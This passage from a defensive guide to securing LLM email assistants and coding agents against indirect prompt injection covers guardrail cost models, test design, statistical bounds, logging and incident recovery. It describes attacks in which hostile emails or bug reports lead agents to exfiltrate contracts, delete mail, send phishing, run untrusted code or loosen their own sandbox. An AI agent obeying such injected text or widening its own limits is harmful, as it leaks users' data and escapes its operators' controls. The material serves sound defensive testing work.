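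900 × 0.001 × $100 + 100 × 0.001 × $50,000 = $90 + $5,000 = $5,090

The next table adds the cost of each protection to the loss that remains, then repeats the calculation with a rate ten times higher.

| Set-up | Total yearly cost at 0.1% | Total yearly cost at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Free sending | $5,090 | $50,900 |
| Free sending with a detector | $3,018 | $12,180 |
| Restricted sending | $10,140 | $11,400 |
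| Restricted sending with a detector | $12,028 | $12,280 |

At the published rate, the detector alone is the cheapest choice. At ten times that rate, restricted sending is slightly cheaper. The two cost the same at a rate of about 0.9%. The firm can't use published rates to choose between them, because the rates for Fable 5.1 range from 0.1% on the competition benchmark to 2.64% in browser tasks without safeguards. At 2.64%, restricted sending would cost about $13,700 a year and the detector alone about $28,900.

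But underestimating the rate could cost the firm more than overestimating it. If the firm restricts sending and the rate turns out to be 0.1%, it will have spent about $7,100 more than it needed to. If it relies on the detector and the rate is 2.64%, it loses about $15,200 more than it would have with restricted sending, and the gap grows at higher rates. The detector's assumed 80% is also less dependable than a limit in ordinary code, because attackers who adapt can get past most detectors.

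These results also show how much a more robust model is worth. With free sending, moving from a model with a 1% rate to one with a 0.1% rate saves about $45,800 a year, so the firm is relying on the published rate being accurate. Restricted sending limits the damage, so the same move saves only $1,260 and the firm can choose its model mostly on price and quality.

An approval step would protect less than restricted sending, so it works better as an addition than as a substitute. In Yan's simulation, people approved about 40% of the assistant's unrequested actions. If users approved harmful emails at that rate, the expected loss from theft would still be $2,000 a year at 0.1% and $20,000 at 1%.

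Some protections are worth adding at either rate because they have few drawbacks. The firm should remove the assistant's tools for permanently deleting email and changing forwarding settings, and display links as plain text. It should also let users start specific tasks, such as drafting replies to today's customers, instead of asking the assistant to handle the inbox. OpenAI gives Atlas users similar advice because broad requests leave more room for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

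The detector saves money at both rates if the assistant can send freely, but at neither rate if sending is restricted. A firm that buys the detector before restricting sending might keep paying for it after the restriction has removed most of the losses the detector was meant to prevent.

The averages hide the possibility of ruin. Suppose one customer's mailbox contains merger papers whose theft would cost the firm $5 million and force it to close. A single attack a year on those papers would add an expected loss of

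1 × 0.001 × $5,000,000 = $5,000

which is the same as for the 100 ordinary thefts. But the firm could pay for an ordinary theft and carry on. With the papers in reach, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing each year, or 1 in 100 at the higher rate, and it doesn't know which rate is right. Blocking the assistant from that folder costs almost nothing, so the firm should do it even if it believes the lower figure.

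The number of attacks is the least certain input, since nobody has published a count for mailboxes. The table's last column, where the rate is ten times higher, also shows the effect of ten times as many attacks, because *n* and *p* are multiplied. The firm's real losses would also be more uneven than the table shows, because all the customers share one assistant. There might be no thefts for several years and then dozens in a week.

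Since the firm can't rely on averages alone, it is sensible to restrict sending, add the cheap limits and set up an alert on blocked calls. The detector is worth adding only if tests show that it catches something the limits miss.

### The coding agent

A coding agent that can run shell commands can do far more damage with one mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 hostile texts reach it in a year and that each successful attack costs $1 million because the agent has credentials for the company's live systems. If 0.1% of the attacks succeed, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. At 9.26%, the rate that the older version of Gray Swan's automated attacker achieved in coding tests of Fable 5.1, it is about $1.85 million. Removing those credentials is worthwhile at either rate, and it usually causes little disruption because most programming tasks don't need them.

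The developer could choose this set of protections:

1. Run the agent in a sandbox that contains only the current project, and keep the sandbox's settings where the agent can't change them.
2. Give it a token that covers one repository and expires after the task.
3. Allow network connections only to the hosts that the project needs.
4. Keep the credentials for live systems in a separate release process that a person starts.
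5. Use the provider's action classifier, or a similar one, for commands that the sandbox permits but that could still do harm.
6. Stop the agent automatically after repeated blocked actions.

Lists of approved commands are a poor replacement for the sandbox. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP. According to Fogel, such lists helped the attacker in some attacks because the developer had already approved the commands the attack needed, and in others the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox. Fogel also argues that monitoring has to work as fast as the agent does, since an attack can unfold in minutes and a daily log review would come too late to stop it.

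A more robust model leaves fewer injections for the other protections to stop. But every item on the list still applies, because published attack success rates in coding range from below 1% to above 90%, depending on the attacker.

Even with all six protections, a hostile bug report could lead the agent to write a security flaw into the project, and the flaw would leave the sandbox as soon as a reviewer accepted the change. Reviewers become more lenient as they get used to an agent's work, so the developer should require automated security tests and a second reviewer for changes to login, payment or encryption code.

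Some companies want an agent to repair live systems overnight with nobody watching. That job needs the credentials that the fourth protection takes away. The developer could replace them with a few fixed operations for the agent to choose from, such as restarting a server or restoring the previous version. If the job requires unrestricted access and the company couldn't survive its misuse, the NCSC's advice applies, and a language model shouldn't do it.

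## Testing the application and judging the provider's mitigations

The firm chose protections for its email assistant using published rates and invented costs. Before launch, it can replace some of those figures with measurements. It checks the provider's evidence first, because this is quick and shows what its own tests still need to cover.

### Six questions about the provider's evidence

| Question | What a good answer includes | What a missing answer implies |
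|---|---|---|
| Did the test use the model and settings that you will use? | The exact version, the thinking and effort settings, and the share of answers from a fallback model | The rate may belong to another model |
| Did it cover the same kind of work? | A separate rate for coding, browsing, computer use or tool use | Your kind of work is untested |
| Could the attacker adapt to this model? | How the attacker developed the attacks, and against which model | The rate covers known attacks, and a determined attacker will probably do better |
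| How many attempts and scenarios were there? | Both numbers, with a rate for each | You can't tell how the model holds up against repeated attempts |
| Do you get the safeguards that were on? | Written confirmation for the service you buy | Use the rate without safeguards |
| Did anyone outside the company test it? | A named tester and a description of the method | Use the rate to compare the provider's own models, but not to compare providers |

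If an answer is missing, the firm can't use the figure to justify leaving out a guardrail, though the gap doesn't mean that the model is weak.

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness against known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. The test is close to what an email assistant does, but the attacker didn't adapt to the model's defenses. GPT-5.4 had scored 0.998, so a drop of only 0.035 in the score means the share of attacks that succeeded rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

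According to the same article, Opus 4.8 comes without Anthropic's browser safeguards when customers use it through the API. A firm that builds on the model this way therefore can't quote the 0.5% figure, which was measured with those safeguards in place.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has better evidence on some points. Gray Swan, an outside tester, replayed 85 recorded sessions of coding agents and personal assistants, each from a point where a malicious outsider could have added text. But Gray Swan had trained its attacker against Claude models, so the attacks weren't tailored to Beam. Each attack also had a goal the agent could achieve in a single turn. Stealing the contract takes the email assistant at least two turns, because it has to open the document before sending it.

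### Testing the limits without a model

The firm can test part of its application without running a model. An engineer replaces the model with a short script that makes the most harmful tool calls in the inventory, such as sending the contract to a stranger, deleting unread mail or changing the forwarding address. The harness should block every call.

This test applies the inventory's assumption that the model obeys whatever it reads. It costs almost nothing to run, so the firm can repeat it after every code change. If the harness lets a forbidden call through, the developer has found a bug that improving the model would not fix.

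The script can't show how often a real model would try to make those calls, or what it would do within the limits. To find out, the firm has to run the complete assistant on hostile emails.

### Checking for harm by program

*AutoPI* (2026) describes the usual form of a test case, which pairs an ordinary user task with a task the attacker wants done. A program then checks either the tool calls or the final state of the test environment to determine whether the attacker's task was carried out.

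For the email assistant, the environment is a test mailbox with invented people and documents. The firm can take the outcomes straight from its inventory:

| Harmful outcome | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| A contract reaches a stranger | The recipients, text and attachments of every outgoing message |
| Prices leave in the address of an image or link | Every address in the summary and every web request |
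| Unread mail disappears | The mailbox before and after the run |
| A customer gets a false payment request | Any payment details that the user didn't supply |
| A planted note changes a later session | The saved notes, and then the tool calls in a second session |
| A summary reports something untrue | Amounts, names and dates, with a person reading a sample |

Developers who check only the assistant's replies would miss many successful injections. In the public competition behind its benchmark, Gray Swan asked participants to hijack an agent without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model.

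Programs can also get the score wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted as a success, but 1.2% when the scorer also checked the details of the call. The email assistant sends legitimate replies all day, so a program that checked only for use of the sending tool would report thefts that never happened.

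A test that only searches outgoing mail for a marker phrase planted in the contract would miss an assistant that paraphrased the contract. *CounterSteer* (2026) avoids this by comparing each attacked run with a run of the same task without an attack. The firm can do the same and look at any recipient, attachment or deletion that appears only in the attacked run. A model's behaviour varies between runs, so someone should check these differences before counting them as effects of the attack.

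The test must also record whether the assistant read the hostile email. *pikit* (2026), a public toolkit with an adapter for agents that sort email, puts attacks that never reached the model and attacks that failed in the same group. If the assistant opened only half of the hostile emails, the reported attack success rate would be about half the rate among the emails it read. The toolkit leaves out runs that timed out or crashed, so the firm should count those separately and find out why they stopped.

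### Measuring usefulness in the same runs

An assistant that does nothing resists every attack, so the firm needs the share of legitimate tasks completed and the number of false alarms as well as the attack success rate. All three figures must come from the same version with the same settings. Otherwise a supplier could use a strict detector threshold to demonstrate security and a loose one to demonstrate usefulness.

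Each ordinary task should run once with an attack and once without. The harmless emails should include many that make requests, such as one from a supplier asking for confirmation of a delivery, because a detector is likely to mistake these for attacks.

The firm should also check that the assistant can do its ordinary job before testing attacks on it. *CounterSteer* reports that Llama-3.1-8B completed only 13 to 15 of 56 ordinary tasks, and that tests on this model distinguished poorly between good and bad defences.

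The firm should set its pass marks before it sees any results. A single successful theft or permanent deletion should delay the launch. The firm can accept a small rate of distorted summaries, as long as users can open the original email.

### Attacks written for this assistant

Public test suites are an inexpensive way to start testing. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), is a corrected and extended version of the AgentDojo benchmark. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* is a packaged version that measures both task completion and resistance to attack. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) covers attacks that arrive through services such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. Dingeto and Leeney argue that most earlier suites underestimate the threat because they replay the same attack in a handful of services.

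None of these suites contains the firm's own tools or standing instructions. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) notes that each of its test cases fits the tools, records and decisions of one simulated environment and would need redesigning for a real deployment. A good score on a public suite therefore justifies moving to the next stage of testing, but not launching the application.

CAISI's agent hijacking evaluation shows how to design that next stage. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing faults in AgentDojo's test cases and adding harms that the benchmark lacked:

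- For running hostile code, they gave the agent a command line in an isolated environment that stood in for the user's computer. The injected task was to download a program from an untrusted address and run it.
- For mass theft, injected tasks included sending all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient.
- For phishing, the agent was to send a personalised email with a suspect link to everyone the user had a meeting with.

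The agent often followed the malicious instructions in all three areas. New attacks tailored to the model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, so a team that tested only with the old attacks would have underestimated the risk about sevenfold.

The firm should hold back some tasks from its testers, as CAISI does. The testers practise on half of the scenarios, and only their results on the other half count. This shows whether an attack works in general or only on the email it was written for.

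*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, October 2026), the 14-model study, describes its method as "adaptive" and "isolated-variable". Isolating a variable means changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. The firm could run the same hostile emails with and without its detector, while keeping the model, settings and limits on sending fixed. This would show whether the detector catches anything that the limits miss, a question left open by the firm's budget.

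Without this control, even a large test can leave the cause unclear. Nguyen and colleagues ran 19 models through 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios, totaling 41,824 attacked runs. Attack success was associated with run length, but they say only controlled experiments could establish whether length was the cause.

An injection's position can also affect whether it works. In roughly 40,000 trials, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents that models were grading. Most frontier models were hardly affected, but Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to long-winded injections at the beginning or middle of longer papers. The firm should therefore test hostile text in different parts of an email, in quoted messages and in attachments.

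Automated attackers can cover many such variations, but Anthropic says that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks. The firm should hire such researchers for a few days and authorise them in writing to attack a test copy of the assistant. They need to know how the assistant works, including its guardrails. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* assumes that the attacker has this knowledge and controls at least one source of untrusted content, but not the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. The test copy should also use the firm's own mail server, because an outside service may suspend an account that suddenly receives thousands of hostile messages, as Google did during the OpenClaw challenge.

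Testers who report 500 successful attack emails may have found the same weakness 500 times. Zorz (2026) warns about this in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* and reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. The firm should group successful attacks by the path and weakness they used before it decides what to fix.

### What zero successes prove

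Suppose the testers break none of the firm's scenarios. For *n* randomly chosen scenarios, the same calculation as for the 6,000 failed emails gives a 95% upper bound on *p*, the share of similar scenarios that are breakable:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

| Separate scenarios, none broken | Upper bound on the share that is breakable |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 110 | 2.7% |
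| 330 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*DefenseComposer* (2026) gives 8.8% for 40 runs without a success, because it uses a slightly more cautious formula called the Wilson interval.

Repeated attempts on one scenario don't count as new scenarios. For Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1 with auto mode, the upper bound of about 0.3% depends on treating all 1,100 attempts as independent. They covered only 110 scenarios, so it is safer to assume that up to 2.7% of similar scenarios could be breakable.

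For example, if 2.5% of scenarios fail at the first attempt and the rest never fail, the chance that a test of 110 scenarios includes none of the failing ones is 0.975^110, or about 6%. Making a thousand attempts at each scenario instead of ten wouldn't change that, because extra attempts help only with scenarios that fail occasionally.

CAISI's results show how strongly an attempt's success can depend on the scenario. The average success rate reached only 80% after 25 attempts, but practically every attack would have succeeded if each attempt had an independent 57% chance.

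With the invented costs in the firm's budget, restricting what the assistant can send became the cheaper choice once more than about 0.9% of attacks succeeded. To justify free sending with a detector, the firm would have to test the undefended assistant on about 330 separate scenarios without a single successful attack. Writing that many scenarios could cost more than the restriction.

The bound also applies only to scenarios like the ones tested, and attackers don't choose theirs at random. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark of long business tasks, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, so finding no successful attacks on the other benchmarks would not have predicted these.

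If one of 110 scenarios fails, the bound is about 4.2%. The firm can't bring the bound back down to 2.7% by fixing that scenario and rerunning the same test, because it has now adjusted the assistant to the test. It needs new scenarios to measure the repaired version.

### When to test again

A test result describes one version of the application. Each of these changes calls for more testing:

| Change | What to rerun |
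|---|---|
| A new model version or a different model | Everything, including new attacks from human testers |
| A different fallback model, or more frequent fallbacks | All hostile emails, with results separated by the model that answered |
| A new tool, permission or data source | The inventory first, then the scripted calls and new scenarios for each added path |
| New standing instructions, settings or detector threshold | All hostile and harmless emails |
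| A newly published attack on a similar product | A scenario based on that attack, with several variations |

A newer model can be more vulnerable than its predecessor. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 on robustness, and Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding test. Switching to a cheaper model can also increase vulnerability. CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models. In some cases, the DeepSeek models sent phishing emails, ran malicious programs and gave away login credentials.

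Providers can change a fallback or a safeguard while the firm's code stays the same, so the firm should test the application every week with a small, fixed set of hostile emails. These will soon become known attacks, so passing the test shows only that nothing has obviously got worse. Small changes in either direction mean little. For example, a rise from two broken scenarios to five out of 110 could easily be chance.

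### Logs, off switches and recovery

The firm also has to notice attacks that its tests missed, and it can't rely on the model to report them. In the grading study, models that resisted an injection almost never mentioned it. Nguyen and colleagues found that agents rarely refused explicitly. So a user may see an ordinary summary whether the attack succeeded, failed or never happened.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, assigns monitoring for unusual behaviour to the companies that deploy agents, along with audit logs for investigating incidents where appropriate. For the email assistant, a useful log entry contains:

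- the user's request and an identifier for every email and attachment that the model read
- the model that answered, its settings and the versions of any safeguards
- each tool call in full, and whether the harness allowed it
- the exact text of each approval request and the user's answer

These logs will contain private mail, so the firm should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. The assistant should have no access to the logs, because an injection could make it read or erase them. Logged emails are still untrusted, so a second model that summarises the logs could follow an injection in one of the emails.

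The firm also needs a way to switch off each tool separately. The switch belongs in the harness or the mail service, because a model that is following someone else's instructions may ignore an order to stop sending. It must work on sessions already running as well as new ones. The assistant can still save drafts when sending is off, so staff will hesitate less to use the switch. They should practise using it before launch.

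After a successful attack, the firm could work through these steps:

1. Switch off the tools involved, and cancel the assistant's credentials.
2. Save the logs and the hostile email before any automatic deletion removes them.
3. Search every customer's mailbox for similar messages, because all the customers share one assistant.
4. Restore deleted mail, undo changed settings and remove any notes saved since the message arrived.
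5. Replace any passwords or access keys that the attacker may have read.
6. Tell the affected customers what left their mailboxes, and check whether data protection law requires notice to a regulator.
7. Close the path with a limit in the harness, add new scenarios for it and repeat the tests.
8. Turn the tools back on one at a time.

A good recovery plan makes it safer to let the assistant archive mail, because the firm can restore a deleted email. Since the firm can't get a stolen contract back, the plan doesn't make it safer to let the assistant send documents freely.

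### When the provider's mitigations are enough

The simplest way to judge is to imagine that the provider's mitigations have failed. If the developer could accept what happens next, they can be the only protection against prompt injection. These signs point that way:

- The application has no private data and no tools that change anything, and nobody makes an important decision from its output alone.
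- Every possible harm is cheap, easy to notice and reversible, even if many users suffer it at once.
- The provider's figures cover the same model, settings and kind of work, with the safeguards that this customer gets, and an outside attacker who could adapt.
- The developer's own tests found no harmful outcome, and the upper bound for that number of scenarios is still affordable.

The first or second sign can be enough by itself, as it is for the summariser of public documents. The last two are estimates of how often attacks succeed, so they can't justify risking an attack that the firm couldn't survive.

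The developer needs guardrails as well if any of these is true:

- Untrusted content can influence a model that has access to private data and a way to send it out.
- A single tool call could cause a loss that the firm can't reverse or afford.
- The published rate depends on safeguards that the customer doesn't get, or the provider can't say whether the customer gets them.
- Outsiders can buy the application and practise on their own copy.
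- One of the developer's tests ended in serious harm.

The email assistant meets the first condition if it can read the whole mailbox and reply to a stranger. Developers can remove most of that exposure by restricting each reply to the content of its own conversation. The provider's mitigations then mainly have to prevent distorted summaries and bad drafts, which users can correct if they check them against the original email.
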